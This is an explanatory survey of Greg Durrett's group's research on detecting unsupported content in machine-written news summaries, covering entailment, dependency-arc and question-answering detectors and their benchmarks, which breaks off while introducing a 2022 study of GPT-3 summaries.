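# Greg Durrett's research on the factuality and faithfulness of generated text

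## Faithfulness, factuality and textual entailment before 2020

Computer programs that summarize, paraphrase or answer questions write fluently, but some of their statements have no basis in the source document. Researchers in natural language processing usually call such statements hallucinations. In the late 2010s several groups began to build detectors that judge whether a source document supports a machine-written text. Greg Durrett, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), has worked on this problem with his students since 2020. Their first papers deal largely with summaries of news articles. They started with existing terminology, two existing datasets and one promising method, textual entailment, whose weaknesses other groups had already begun to document.

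Durrett received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, taught at the University of Texas at Austin from 2017 to 2025, and then moved to NYU, where he leads the TAUR Lab (Text Analysis, Understanding, and Reasoning). Tanya Goyal, who finished a doctorate in the lab in 2023 and now teaches at Cornell, wrote the earliest of these papers with him. Later ones were led by Ryo Kamoi, a master's student until 2023, and Liyan Tang, who completed a doctorate in 2026 and went to Google Research. Philippe Laban co-wrote two of the papers with Tang. On his web page, Durrett says the group aims to give language models new capabilities, make them more reliable, and assess their output to find where the best current systems are strong or weak. In the abstract of a February 2025 talk, he argued that further progress depends on automated, fine-grained evaluation of what models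 write, and that analysing hallucinations can help reduce them. The lab also studies other topics, such as the effect of telling a model how likely it is to succeed at a task, which Durrett (2026) discussed in *LLM Reasoning Beyond Scaling*.

### Support from the source and truth about the world

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a study by Google researchers, distinguishes factuality from faithfulness. A statement is factual, in the strict sense, if it is true of the world, and a text is faithful if its source supports everything in it. One example in the paper is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A summary might say, "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election." This is true but unfaithful, because the year appears nowhere in the article.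 A summary can also be faithful but false if it repeats a newspaper's mistake. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction. Fact checking tests a claim against all available knowledge, while checking a summary against its source doesn't guarantee that the source is right.

Durrett and his co-authors often write "factuality" when they mean faithfulness. For instance, in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) define a "factuality model" as one that predicts whether the source document supports all the information in a summary, regardless of whether that information is true. They concede in a footnote that this notion is "ill-defined", because there is no standard for whether an inference, an implication or a piece of common knowledge counts as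 supported, so the answer depends on each dataset's human annotators. They add that the summarizers of the time rarely produced such borderline cases. Human writers do, however. If an article mentions Barack Obama and, separately, the office of President of the United States, a journalist may well write "President Obama" in a summary. Maynez and colleagues count that as unsupported, though few readers would object to it.

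Researchers also disagreed about whether summaries should have to be faithful. Maynez and colleagues held that a summarizer may draw on background knowledge if the additions are true and improve the summary, as a good sports reporter does. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, took the stricter view that the source should support all the information in a summary. In practice, the strict view had little downside at the time, because most unsupported additions were invented and a detector given only the source cannot tell them from true ones. In the Google study, 73.1% of the best system's summaries contained unsupported material, and the annotators unanimously judged only about one in nine of these to be true (7.8% of all the system's summaries).

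Maynez and colleagues also divided errors into two types, a distinction that Durrett's group adopted. An intrinsic error garbles information in the source. For example, one system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" for the Goldsmith article, where Khan is the likely Labour rival and Boris Johnson is the sitting mayor. An extrinsic error adds information absent from the source. Another system called the candidate "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", although the article mentions no Nigel. The unsupported "2016" is also extrinsic, so an extrinsic addition can be true.

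### Two news datasets

Most of the early work rests on two collections of news articles paired with summaries. The older, CNN/DailyMail, pairs each article with highlights that its own authors wrote. It began as a question-answering dataset, and researchers repurposed it for summarization, according to *SummEval* (2020), a comparison of summarization metrics. The highlights run to several sentences and share much of their wording with the article, so a program can do well by copying and trimming. It can do well even if it uses only the start of the article. In *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues asked people to pick out the most important sentences in 100 of the articles and found nearly 60% of the important information in the first third. The best summarizers of the day only slightly outscored a rule that copies the first three sentences.

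Errors on CNN/DailyMail tend to be intrinsic, because they arise when a program shortens a sentence or fuses two. Goyal and Durrett cite a summary in which two Delaware boys are in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but the boys were in hospital after a trip there. In the hand-labelled set they examined, 14% of the machine-written summaries contained an error. The rate depends heavily on the system. Falke and colleagues had nine crowdworkers check each of 100 summaries from three summarizers, and found error rates of 8%, 25% and 26%. The system that stayed closest to the article's wording had the lowest rate.

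XSum, short for "extreme summarization", consists of 226,711 BBC articles. Its makers took the introductory sentence of each article as the summary, which a program has to produce from the rest of the article. But the introductory sentence often gives a full name, year or place that the rest of the article need not repeat, because journalists don't write it as a summary. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators mark unsupported words in the journalists' sentences for 500 articles and in the output of four summarizers. In 76.9% of the journalists' sentences, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported. Nearly all of the unsupported content was extrinsic, with 73.1% of the journalists' sentences containing an extrinsic addition and 7.4% an intrinsic error.

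A summarizer trained on such pairs learns to add plausible detail. The four systems had unsupported content in 73.1% to 79.3% of their summaries, close to the journalists' own rate. But the journalists knew the story, and the researchers presumed the journalists' additions true without checking them, while the systems' additions were mostly guesses. The systems also misrepresented the source far more often than the journalists did, with intrinsic errors in 16.9% to 19.9% of summaries. XSum is therefore a harder and stranger test of a detector than CNN/DailyMail, since a summary that imitates the reference perfectly will usually fail it.

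### Why word overlap misses these errors

The standard score for summaries in this period was ROUGE, which counts the words shared by a summary and a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. None of them uses the source document, and a change of one or two words barely affects the scores, even when it changes the meaning substantially.

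Falke and colleagues found a summarizer's sentence that begins "prince george is due to give birth to her second child" and puts the event in April. The source was about the duchess, his mother. ROUGE can score an error like this above a correct summary. If the reference summary reads "The duchess is due to give birth in April", the false sentence "Prince George is due to give birth in April" shares seven of its nine words with the reference, for a ROUGE-1 score of 78%. The correct sentence "The duchess will have her second child this spring" shares two of its nine words and scores 22%.

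Real summaries with factual errors can also score well on ROUGE. The sentence about "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" being elected mayor received a ROUGE-1 score of 45.7, while the best system in the Google study averaged 38.4 over all 500 articles. Among the three summarizers that Falke and colleagues compared on CNN/DailyMail, the one with the fewest incorrect summaries had the lowest ROUGE scores. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020), which introduced a detector based on question answering, reports that the correlation between ROUGE-2 and human judgments of correctness was about 0.18 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.09 on XSum, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

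### Textual entailment as a ready-made detector

Textual entailment is the relation between two texts when a reader of the first, the premise, would conclude that the second, the hypothesis, is true. Researchers also call the task of recognizing it natural language inference (NLI). A model usually labels each pair as entailed, contradicted, or neutral, where neutral means that the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (Goyal and Durrett, 2020) quotes a typical example from an entailment dataset. The premise is that the Australian Prime Minister, John Howard, has made an unannounced visit to Iraq, the hypothesis is that Howard is a political representative of Australia, and the label is "entailed".

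Textual entailment seemed very well suited to checking summaries. With the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, a summary is faithful if the article entails it. Contradictions and neutral additions both count as errors, and the check doesn't require a reference summary. Large datasets of labelled pairs already existed, and models scored well on them. BERT, a language model that researchers adapted to many such tasks, reached 83.6% accuracy on MultiNLI, one of the largest of these datasets.

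Falke and colleagues tested whether an entailment model could pick the most faithful of several summaries that a summarizer proposed for the same article. They scored each summary sentence by the highest entailment probability that any single source sentence gave it, averaged these scores over the summary, and ranked the summary with the highest average first. They tested this on 107 articles, each with five alternative summaries, of which at least one was known to be correct and at least one incorrect. The summarizer's own first choice was incorrect in 42.1% of cases. Reranking with BERT reduced this to 28.0%, although a perfect ranking would have reached zero. Two of the other four entailment models increased the error rate. On new test articles, the team had only a weaker model available, and reranking with it raised the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29%.

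One of their examples suggests why. The source sentence describes a home "built for" a former Australian prime minister that has just "been opened for inspection". A summarizer condensed this to the claim that the home "was built for inspection". All five entailment models gave that claim a probability of 96% or more. Nearly every word of it occurs in the source, and entailment models are known to rely on word overlap, a weakness ROUGE also has.

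### Balanced accuracy

To compare detectors, researchers need a score that is still informative when errors are rare. Suppose that the source supports 90 of 100 summaries. A detector that passes all 100 has an accuracy of 90% but finds no errors. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported ones. For this detector, those are 100% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as for guessing. A second detector might catch seven of the ten errors and wrongly flag 18 of the 90 good summaries. Its plain accuracy is lower, at 79%, but its balanced accuracy is higher, at 75%. However, only seven of its 25 warnings would be correct, which matters to anyone who has to check them.

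Ordinary entailment models did badly by this measure. Kryściński and colleagues labelled 503 summary sentences from CNN/DailyMail systems by hand and tested a BERT model trained on MultiNLI. Its balanced accuracy was 51.5%. The same model trained on a fact-checking dataset reached 52.1%, and their own detector, trained on artificially corrupted sentences, reached 74.2%.

Maynez and colleagues at Google had a better result. On XSum, they found a correlation of 0.431 between entailment scores and human judgments of faithfulness, against 0.197 for ROUGE-1. When they used entailment to choose among the four systems' summaries, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system. The two findings are compatible because correlation measures whether better summaries tend to score higher, while balanced accuracy depends on a correct yes or no for each summary.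 The training also differed, since Kryściński and colleagues had removed the neutral examples, the category into which an extrinsic addition would normally fall. Maynez and colleagues were cautious about relying on entailment alone, because a program can get a perfect score by copying the article's first sentence.

### Two objections by 2020

One of Goyal and Durrett's two complaints about entailment models was that the training data do not resemble the task. Entailment datasets mostly pair one short sentence with another, whereas the support for a summary may be scattered across an article. Summarizers also make errors such as attaching the wrong subject to a verb or confusing names and numbers, and Kryściński and colleagues thought these were probably too specific to occur in datasets made for other purposes. The correct pairs differ too. Going from "prime minister" to "political representative"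 is a valid entailment, but Goyal and Durrett thought a narrower relation, close to paraphrase, was nearer to what a summary should contain.

They also objected that a verdict on a whole sentence does not show where the error is. In the sentence about Prince George, only the subject is wrong, but the label "not entailed" does not show that. Kryściński and colleagues found some evidence that locating the error helps. They built a version of their detector that highlights the suspect words and the relevant passage of the article. Crowdworkers took an average of 178 seconds per item with the highlights and 225 without them. Agreement among the workers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, rose from 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low. Goyal and Durrett went further, replacing the single verdict with a separate judgment on each grammatical link in the sentence.

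## Locating errors within a summary, 2020–2021

Goyal and Durrett named their 2020 method dependency arc entailment (DAE). A dependency arc is a grammatical link between two words in a sentence, such as a verb and its subject. Each arc expresses a small claim, which the source may or may not support. In an example from their 2021 paper, one arc of a summary links "seven" to "games" and another links "games" to "arrested". The article supports the first arc because it mentions seven games, but it doesn't support the second because the games were not what was arrested.

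### How DAE works

A parser first finds the arcs in the generated sentence. DAE ignores arcs that carry little meaning, such as those to punctuation, articles and auxiliary verbs. ELECTRA, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters, then reads the source and the generated sentence together and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each word in its context. For each arc, DAE joins the vectors of the two linked words to a vector for the type of link. A final layer turns the result into a probability that the source supports the arc, which is labeled either supported or unsupported.

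The score of a generated sentence *h* against a source *x* is the average over its arcs:

$$F(h,x)=\frac{1}{|d(h)|}\sum_{a\in d(h)}F_a(a,x)$$

Here *d(h)* is the set of arcs in the sentence and *F<sub>a</sub>* is the probability for a single arc. Strictly, one unsupported arc should fail a sentence, but an average can hide it. If nine arcs score 0.95 and a tenth scores 0.05, the average is 0.86. Goyal and Durrett tried using the lowest arc score instead, but found it very unstable. An average is good enough for ranking two versions of a sentence, which was the main test in 2020. In 2021, when they needed a yes or no for each summary, they switched to the strict rule.

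DAE's arcs do not mark negation or quantifiers such as "all" and "some", so the detector relies on the word vectors to represent them. It also cannot detect omissions. If the source is "In the morning, he goes jogging" and the output is only "In the morning", DAE gives a high score because the source supports every remaining arc.

### Labels from a paraphrase model

DAE needs labelled arcs for training, and these are hard to get from people because annotators would have to understand grammatical labels and judge each arc in isolation from the rest of the sentence. Goyal and Durrett therefore derived the labels automatically from a dataset of sentences paired with paraphrases. They ran a paraphrase model on 20,000 of the pairs and kept its ten most probable outputs for each sentence, assuming that the lowest-ranked would contain the most errors.

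An arc was labelled supported if it also occurred in the input sentence or in the dataset's own paraphrase, which was treated as correct. New arcs in the three lowest-ranked outputs were labelled unsupported, except those that also appeared in the top-ranked output, which were left unlabelled because they might well be right. This gave about 520,000 training arcs, roughly 70% of them supported.

The authors labelled the arcs of 100 sentence pairs by hand and agreed with the automatic labels 82% of the time. Some disagreements came from valid synonyms that the procedure had marked as errors, and others from arcs that matched the input exactly but occurred in the wrong context. The dataset's paraphrases were also noisy because they came from machine translation.

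Goyal and Durrett compared this with a cruder way to make errors, swapping words of the same part of speech. A detector trained on swapped words was 98.5% accurate on other swapped words, but only 71.6% on arcs from the paraphrase model and 29.6% on correct synonym replacements. They concluded that errors introduced by rule do not cover the range of what a text generator produces. A year later they found a similar problem with their own paraphrase data.

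### The ranking test

The main test used 373 source sentences that Falke and colleagues had collected from CNN/DailyMail, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence about the same content. A detector succeeds on an item if it scores the correct sentence higher, so guessing yields 50%. Crowdworkers chose correctly 83.9% of the time.

DAE reached 83.6%. The best sentence-level entailment model, ELECTRA trained on MultiNLI, reached 82.0%, and the BERT version reached 72.3%. QAGS, the question-answering detector from *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, scored 72.1%. It generates questions from the summary, answers them separately from the summary and the source, and compares the answers. Kryściński and colleagues had reported 70.0% for their detector. Counting the share of a summary's arcs that also occur in the source gave 74.8%, which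 suggests that some of the more elaborate detectors missed simple grammatical relations.

DAE's lead over the best entailment model is about six of the 373 items. Goyal and Durrett add in a footnote that the entailment model's best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) beat DAE's best. They had selected checkpoints by accuracy on each model's own training task, which worked poorly for the entailment model because its ranking accuracy swung up and down during training while its accuracy on MultiNLI rose steadily. DAE's ranking accuracy was steadier, which is useful to anyone who has no labelled summaries for choosing a checkpoint, but the test doesn't show that DAE was the more accurate detector.

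Training both kinds of model on the same sentences gives a better argument for judging arcs. With the paraphrase data, the arc-level model scored 83.6% on the summary test and the sentence-level model 73.9%. This comparison somewhat favours arcs, because the dataset had no sentence-level errors, so the researchers had to count every low-ranked output as wrong. The sentence-level model may have learned to tell the dataset's paraphrases from generated ones. But the gap was almost the same, 78.5% against 68.8%, when they took the training sentences from MultiNLI, which has proper sentence-level labels. The arc-level model therefore learned more from limited data, although a sentence-level model trained on all of MultiNLI closed most of the gap.

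On a similar test with paraphrases of 100 sentences, DAE and the full entailment model both scored 79.0%. The paraphrases came from the same model that had generated the errors in DAE's training data, and DAE had become too likely to reject any arc absent from the input. In one case it rejected "changes" as a replacement for "variations".

### Real errors and synthetic ones

In 2021 Goyal and Durrett asked whether synthetic training errors resembled the mistakes of actual summarizers. They sorted errors into four categories and divided the first three into intrinsic and extrinsic:

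- **Entity errors** concern names, quantities and dates. For an article about a dispute over Apple's iPad, in which the lawyer is Paul Anastassiou and the network operator is Telstra, "Paul Telstra" would be an intrinsic error.
- **Event errors** are wrong claims about what happened or who did it. An invented press conference would be extrinsic.
- **Noun-phrase errors** affect other descriptions, for example when a summary attaches the wrong modifier to a noun.
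- **Other errors** include repeated words and ungrammatical text.

The authors applied these categories by hand to 100 XSum summaries from BART, then one of the best summarizers, and to 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries from ten older systems. On XSum, 60% of the errors were extrinsic, while most of those on CNN/DailyMail were intrinsic event errors. The categories were not clear-cut. When both authors annotated the same 50 summaries, they agreed on which words were wrong 74% of the time. Where they agreed on the words, they agreed on the category 84% of the time.

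Goyal and Durrett compared these errors with two kinds of synthetic data. The first followed Kryściński and colleagues, whose program swaps names, numbers and pronouns, adds or removes "not", and duplicates or deletes words at random. It might change "its new iPad" to "its new iPhone" or "her new iPad". Such data are easy to produce in bulk (Kryściński and colleagues made about a million examples), but they contain few event errors, and nearly all of those come from swapped pronouns. Kryściński and colleagues had noticed a related gap. Most of their detector's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people spot easily but are hard to produce by rule. The second kind of data was Goyal and Durrett's own, and used the tenth-ranked paraphrase of each reference summary as the faulty version.

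On CNN/DailyMail, both kinds of synthetic training data worked fairly well. With entity-swap data, DAE reached a balanced accuracy of 76.7% on the 503 summary sentences that Kryściński and colleagues had labelled, and a sentence-level model reached 72.3%. With paraphrase data, they reached 72.1% and 64.4%. All the detectors scored above 90% on unseen synthetic examples, so they had learned to detect artificial errors much better than real ones.

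On XSum the synthetic data were nearly useless. Goyal and Durrett turned to 2,500 summaries in which human annotators had marked unsupported words for Maynez and colleagues. They trained new detectors on 2,000 of these and kept 500 for testing. A summary counted as unfaithful if it contained any marked word. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy on the test summaries, by training data.

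| Detector | Entity swaps | Paraphrase model | 2,000 human-marked summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level model | 50.9% | 54.2% | 65.6% |
| DAE, sentence labels only | 53.6% | 51.6% | 70.9% |
| DAE | 51.2% | 53.0% | 78.7% |

Detectors trained on either synthetic dataset did little better than guessing, although each dataset was at least 20 times the size of the human-annotated one. Goyal and Durrett attributed this to differences between artificial and real errors. A second cause is probably that both synthetic methods treat the reference summaries as faithful, although most of XSum's are not. This trained the detectors to accept the same kind of additions that human annotators had marked as errors.

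The middle row helps explain why DAE did better with human data. Goyal and Durrett trained this version with only a verdict for each summary. Training required it to label every arc of a faithful summary as supported and, in an unfaithful summary, at least one of the arcs that did not occur in the article as unsupported. This version scored about five points higher than the sentence-level model. Adding the words that annotators had marked as errors gained nearly eight more. Goyal and Durrett labelled an arc unsupported if the annotators had marked either of its words. This is less precise than DAE's definition, since marking "games" would also make the arc between "seven" and "games" unsupported.

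Detectors trained on the human labels from XSum did poorly on CNN/DailyMail. The best scored 55.9%, far below the 76.7% achieved there by training on entity swaps. Within XSum, the labels worked well even for summarizers missing from the training data. DAE scored between 74.1% and 85.3% on these, depending on the summarizer, about the same as when the training data included their summaries. New human labels therefore seemed necessary for a new type of summary, but not for a new summarizer producing the same type. This made human labels look indispensable, though Durrett's group returned to synthetic data in 2024 with a different way of making it.

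The word-level markings were also rough. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021), a study of unsupported names and figures in summaries, points out that annotators often marked an entire summary when it missed the article's meaning. Such a label correctly identifies a bad summary but doesn't show which words are wrong. DAE was moderately good at locating errors. On the XSum test set, it flagged 74.7% of the words that annotators had marked, but only 57.5% of the words it flagged were ones they had marked, so its highlights often fell on sound text.

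### Training a summarizer on supported words only

Goyal and Durrett thought that even this imperfect detector could help to clean up XSum's training data. A summarizer normally learns to give a high probability to each word of the reference summary, supported or not. The authors ran DAE on the references and left the unsupported words out of the training objective, by maximizing

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}M_i\log p(S_i\mid D,S_{1:i-1})$$

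where *D* is the article, *S<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th word of the reference summary, and *p* is the probability the summarizer gives that word after seeing the article and the preceding words. The mask *M<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if DAE finds the word supported and 0 if not. A masked word still serves as context for the words after it, but the summarizer gains nothing by predicting it.

They trained three versions of BART on 50,000 XSum examples, using ordinary training, the mask, and loss truncation. Kang and Hashimoto (2020) introduced loss truncation in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*. It skips whole training examples that the model predicts unusually poorly, since these are often the noisy ones. DAE flagged 74.0% of the summaries from ordinary training, 70.9% with loss truncation and 61.4% with the mask. In a human study, summaries were judged factual 37.4% of the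 time with ordinary training, 39.1% with loss truncation and 46.5% with the mask.

The drop in flagged summaries is weak evidence that the summarizer made fewer factual errors. DAE both selected the words to mask and scored the result, so a summarizer that learned to avoid whatever DAE flags would improve its score even where DAE was wrong. The DAE checkpoint found 83.9% of the marked words, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers picked the checkpoint that did best on the test data.

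The human ratings, which don't depend on DAE, moved in the same direction. But they cover only 50 articles, with seven crowdworkers judging each summary, and the paper gives no margin of error. The gain of 9.1 points corresponds to about 32 of 350 judgments. The instructions also told the workers that most claims would be at least mildly incorrect, which may have lowered all three scores. The study makes it likely that masking helped on XSum but doesn't show precisely how much. Even with the mask, workers judged the summary not factual more than half the time.

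Another possibility is that masking just makes a summarizer copy more, which is an easy way to be faithful. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) tested this on two other datasets, Gigaword (news headlines) and WikiHow (one-sentence summaries of instructions). They trained control summarizers to copy to different degrees and had three crowdworkers judge each of 200 summaries per system. On Gigaword, DAE-masked training raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 86.3%, but it also raised the share of words taken from the source from 76.1% to 78.2%. Interpolating between the two nearest controls gives a faithfulness of about 87.5% at that level of copying, so masking did no better than copying more would have. On WikiHow, masking did beat the controls. Loss truncation scored slightly higher than masking on Gigaword, so masking's clear lead over it on XSum did not carry over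 to that dataset.

Durrett's group also looked for a way to train without the detector. In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that BART learns to copy early and picks up XSum's unsupported details later, with less confidence. They trained normally for 5,000 steps and then ignored the half of the words that were hardest to predict. In a reference summary about the rugby player Jack Lam, this excluded "Jack", "Championship" and "until 2018", none of which the article supported. The error rate fell without an increase in copying. Skipping whole summaries did not help, and they suggest this is because three or four wrong words in a 20-word summary hardly change its average difficulty. However, they measured errors only with DAE.

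Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, objected that ignoring a word does not teach the summarizer what to write in its place. In one of their examples, a BBC reference summary mentions £12.8m of funding for a cancer centre, but the article contains no such figure. An ordinary BART model produced six summaries with six different amounts, from £1.2m to £5m. Cao and colleagues added a "reject" option that the model could choose when it had no basis for a name or number, and then penalized candidate summaries in which rejection was likely. With these changes, the model wrote only that details of the centre had been revealed. The share of XSum summaries that DAE accepted rose from 34.6% to 43.4%, and the summaries copied less from the article.

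More recent work trains models to avoid the flagged words. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) cite the 2021 paper's evidence against synthetic errors and use real summaries from four language models, in which GPT-4o flagged the unsupported passages. Their most effective method directly lowers the probability of the flagged words. GPT-4o also supplied one of the three scores used to evaluate the result, so part of their evidence is circular in the same way. The other two scores came from separate models.

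## Testing the detectors on newer summaries and real claims, 2022–2023

DAE checks the grammatical links in a sentence, but the most widely used detectors in 2022 relied on question answering, as QAGS does. Durrett's group found that these detectors did not show where an error was, although researchers had expected them to because each question they generate from a summary concerns a single phrase. The group then found weaknesses in every kind of detector, including its own, on summaries from newer systems and claims written by people.

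### How question-answering detectors work

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, illustrate the idea with the source "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited" and the summary "The Knicks beat the Bucks". The detector selects "the Bucks" and generates the question "Who did the Knicks beat?" The source's answer is "the Rockets", so "the Bucks" gets a low score. The full procedure has five steps:

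1. Select the names and noun phrases in the summary.
2. Generate a question for each phrase, using the summary as context.
3. Answer the question from the summary, and discard it if the answer is not the original phrase.
4. Answer the remaining questions from the source.
5. Score how closely each answer matches the original phrase.

The summary's score is the average over its phrases:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{sim}(a_i,b_i)$$

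Here *n* is the number of phrases, *a<sub>i</sub>* is a phrase in the summary, *b<sub>i</sub>* is the answer to its question found in the source, and *sim* measures how closely the two match. Fabbri and colleagues compared many options for each step. The best combination, QAFactEval, scored 14% higher than earlier question-answering detectors on a benchmark of six datasets and beat the best entailment detector. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* had presented the individual answers as a guide to which words are inconsistent and why, but nobody had tested this systematically.

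### Why they fail to locate errors

Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, ran that test on summaries in which people had marked which words were wrong. They used 46 of the XSum summaries that Goyal and Durrett had annotated in 2021, and 300 summaries from another group's dataset, CLIFF, half from XSum and half from CNN/DailyMail. They compared QAFactEval and the similar QuestEval with DAE and a simple baseline that flags any noun, pronoun, adjective or number that does not occur in the article.

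The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged phrases that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong phrases that the detector flags). The comparison favours the question-answering detectors because it includes only phrases that both evaluated. About a quarter of the wrong words fall outside names and noun phrases.

| Detector | XSum, 2021 annotations | XSum, CLIFF | CNN/DailyMail, CLIFF |
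|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 30 | 64 | 27 |
| DAE | 32 | 78 | 20 |
| QuestEval | 19 | 45 | 6 |
| QAFactEval | 21 | 49 | 13 |

Word matching was better than both question-answering detectors at locating errors on all three test sets. Yet on the 46 XSum summaries, those detectors had been the most accurate at judging each summary as a whole, so a correct judgment does not show that a detector has found the actual error.

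In one example, a summary describes someone who has been collecting matchbox labels for the past 15 years. The article supports "matchbox labels" but never mentions 15 years. To check "matchbox labels", the detector generates the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" A good question-answering model should reply that the article doesn't answer this question, so the detector wrongly flags "matchbox labels". A better question-answering model would not help, because the question itself contains the summary's error.

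Such copying was very common. In the unfaithful XSum summaries from CLIFF, 93.1% of QAFactEval's questions contained an extrinsic error from the summary, and another 6.0% contained only intrinsic ones. On CNN/DailyMail, QAFactEval accepted 92.8% of the sound phrases when the question had copied no error, but 65.4% when it had copied an extrinsic one. Copying does not fully explain why QAFactEval rejected sound phrases, because on the 46 XSum summaries it accepted only 29.3% of them even when the question had copied no error.

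The verdict on the whole summary is much less affected, because only an unfaithful summary has errors to copy. When the detector wrongly rejects a sound phrase in such a summary, it lowers a score that should be low anyway.

Shorter questions copy fewer errors but can be ambiguous. "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in a summary that mentions only Cambridgeshire, but the article also reports rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. To test whether better questions would solve the problem, the authors wrote 2,186 questions themselves for phrases in 150 summaries. For a summary about a government grant towards a new hospital, the shortest question was "What does the plan propose to build?" and the longest also mentioned the £3m grant. The authors' questions located errors no better than QAFactEval's own, whether they were short, intermediate or long. Choosing the best question for each phrase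 did help, but the authors used the correct labels to choose, and a detector doesn't have those labels.

Kamoi and colleagues concluded that designers should prefer entailment. When a question contains nearly everything in a sentence, checking the question and its answer is already close to checking entailment, and comparing answers only adds another source of mistakes. Cattan, Roit and colleagues later combined the two approaches in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (2024). One of their summaries says a man died of measles, but the article does not establish the cause of death. The question "Who died of measles?" therefore makes the correct answer, "a man", look wrong. They instead used minimal question-answer pairs, such as "Who died? A man" and "How someone died? from measles", and had entailment models judge each pair as a small claim. This resembles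 DAE, but annotators without grammatical training can understand the pairs.

Locating errors still depends heavily on suitable training data. On *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of language model answers based on software tool output, a small model trained on similar answers reached an F1 of 79.3 for locating errors. Detectors trained on other data did worse than general language models given only instructions. Some errors also have no exact location. In *MedHal-Loc* (2026), most of the 40 hallucinations examined from a medical dataset were reversed conclusions, in which no single word is the mistake.

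### Old summaries made detectors look better

Detectors also judged whole summaries less reliably than published scores suggested. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine datasets of human judgments into a benchmark, AggreFact, and grouped the summaries by the age of the summarizer. The oldest systems mostly predate the Transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models. The middle group is early Transformers, and the newest is BART, PEGASUS and T5. About 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries came from the oldest group, so an overall score mainly measured how well a detector caught errors that newer systems seldom made.

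The table shows balanced accuracy for five of the nine detectors. SummaC-Conv uses an entailment model to compare every sentence of the summary with every sentence of the source. The ChatGPT detector prompts ChatGPT to judge whether the summary is consistent with the article.

| Detector | CNN/DailyMail, oldest | CNN/DailyMail, newest | XSum, newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 69.7% | 59.4% | 73.1% |
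| QuestEval | 65.2% | 63.7% | 61.6% |
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 61.6% | 65.9% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 70.3% | 67.0% |
| ChatGPT | 74.3% | 66.2% | 62.6% |

QAFactEval was the best detector on the oldest CNN/DailyMail summaries but scored almost 19 points lower on the newest. Tang and colleagues attribute such drops to obvious faults in the old summaries, like repetition, which are easier to detect than the subtler errors of recent systems.

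No detector performed best in every test. DAE led on recent XSum summaries, but it had trained on human annotations of XSum, so its lead may come as much from its training data as from judging arcs. On recent CNN/DailyMail summaries, the ranking depended on how the researchers set the thresholds that turn scores into verdicts. SummaC-Conv led when each dataset had its own threshold, but when each detector used a single threshold, it fell to 61.0% and QuestEval came first with 70.2%, although QuestEval's lead over the other trained detectors was not statistically significant. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) also cast doubt on QuestEval in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, finding that its scores did not rise meaningfully when unfaithful summaries were minimally corrected.

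The human labels were not entirely reliable either. While removing duplicates, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that were labelled faithful in one dataset and unfaithful in another. In 98 cases, the conflict was between the annotations by Maynez and colleagues and those in FRANK, a dataset labelled by crowdworkers. Tang and colleagues settled all 100 by their own judgment. The labels in these two datasets also differed on the types of error in the XSum summaries they shared. Some of a detector's apparent errors may therefore reflect disagreement among people about what counts as supported.

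Detectors with similar accuracy can differ widely in which claims they flag. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared two newer detectors with average balanced accuracies of 77.4% and 76.2%. On five of 14 datasets, the detectors agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them had flagged. Developers studying a system's errors could easily reach different conclusions depending on which detector they used.

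### Summaries from GPT-3

The newest summarizers in AggreFact had been trained on article–summary pairs, but by 2022 a general language model could summarize an article on request. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with BRIO and T0. BRIO was one of the best specially trained summarizers, with separate versions for CNN/DailyMail and XSum. T0 was trained to follow instructions for many tasks, including summarization. The researchers used 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from the spring and early summer of 2022, because older articles might have been in GPT-3's training data. Three people read the summaries of each article and chose the best and worst, with ties allowed.

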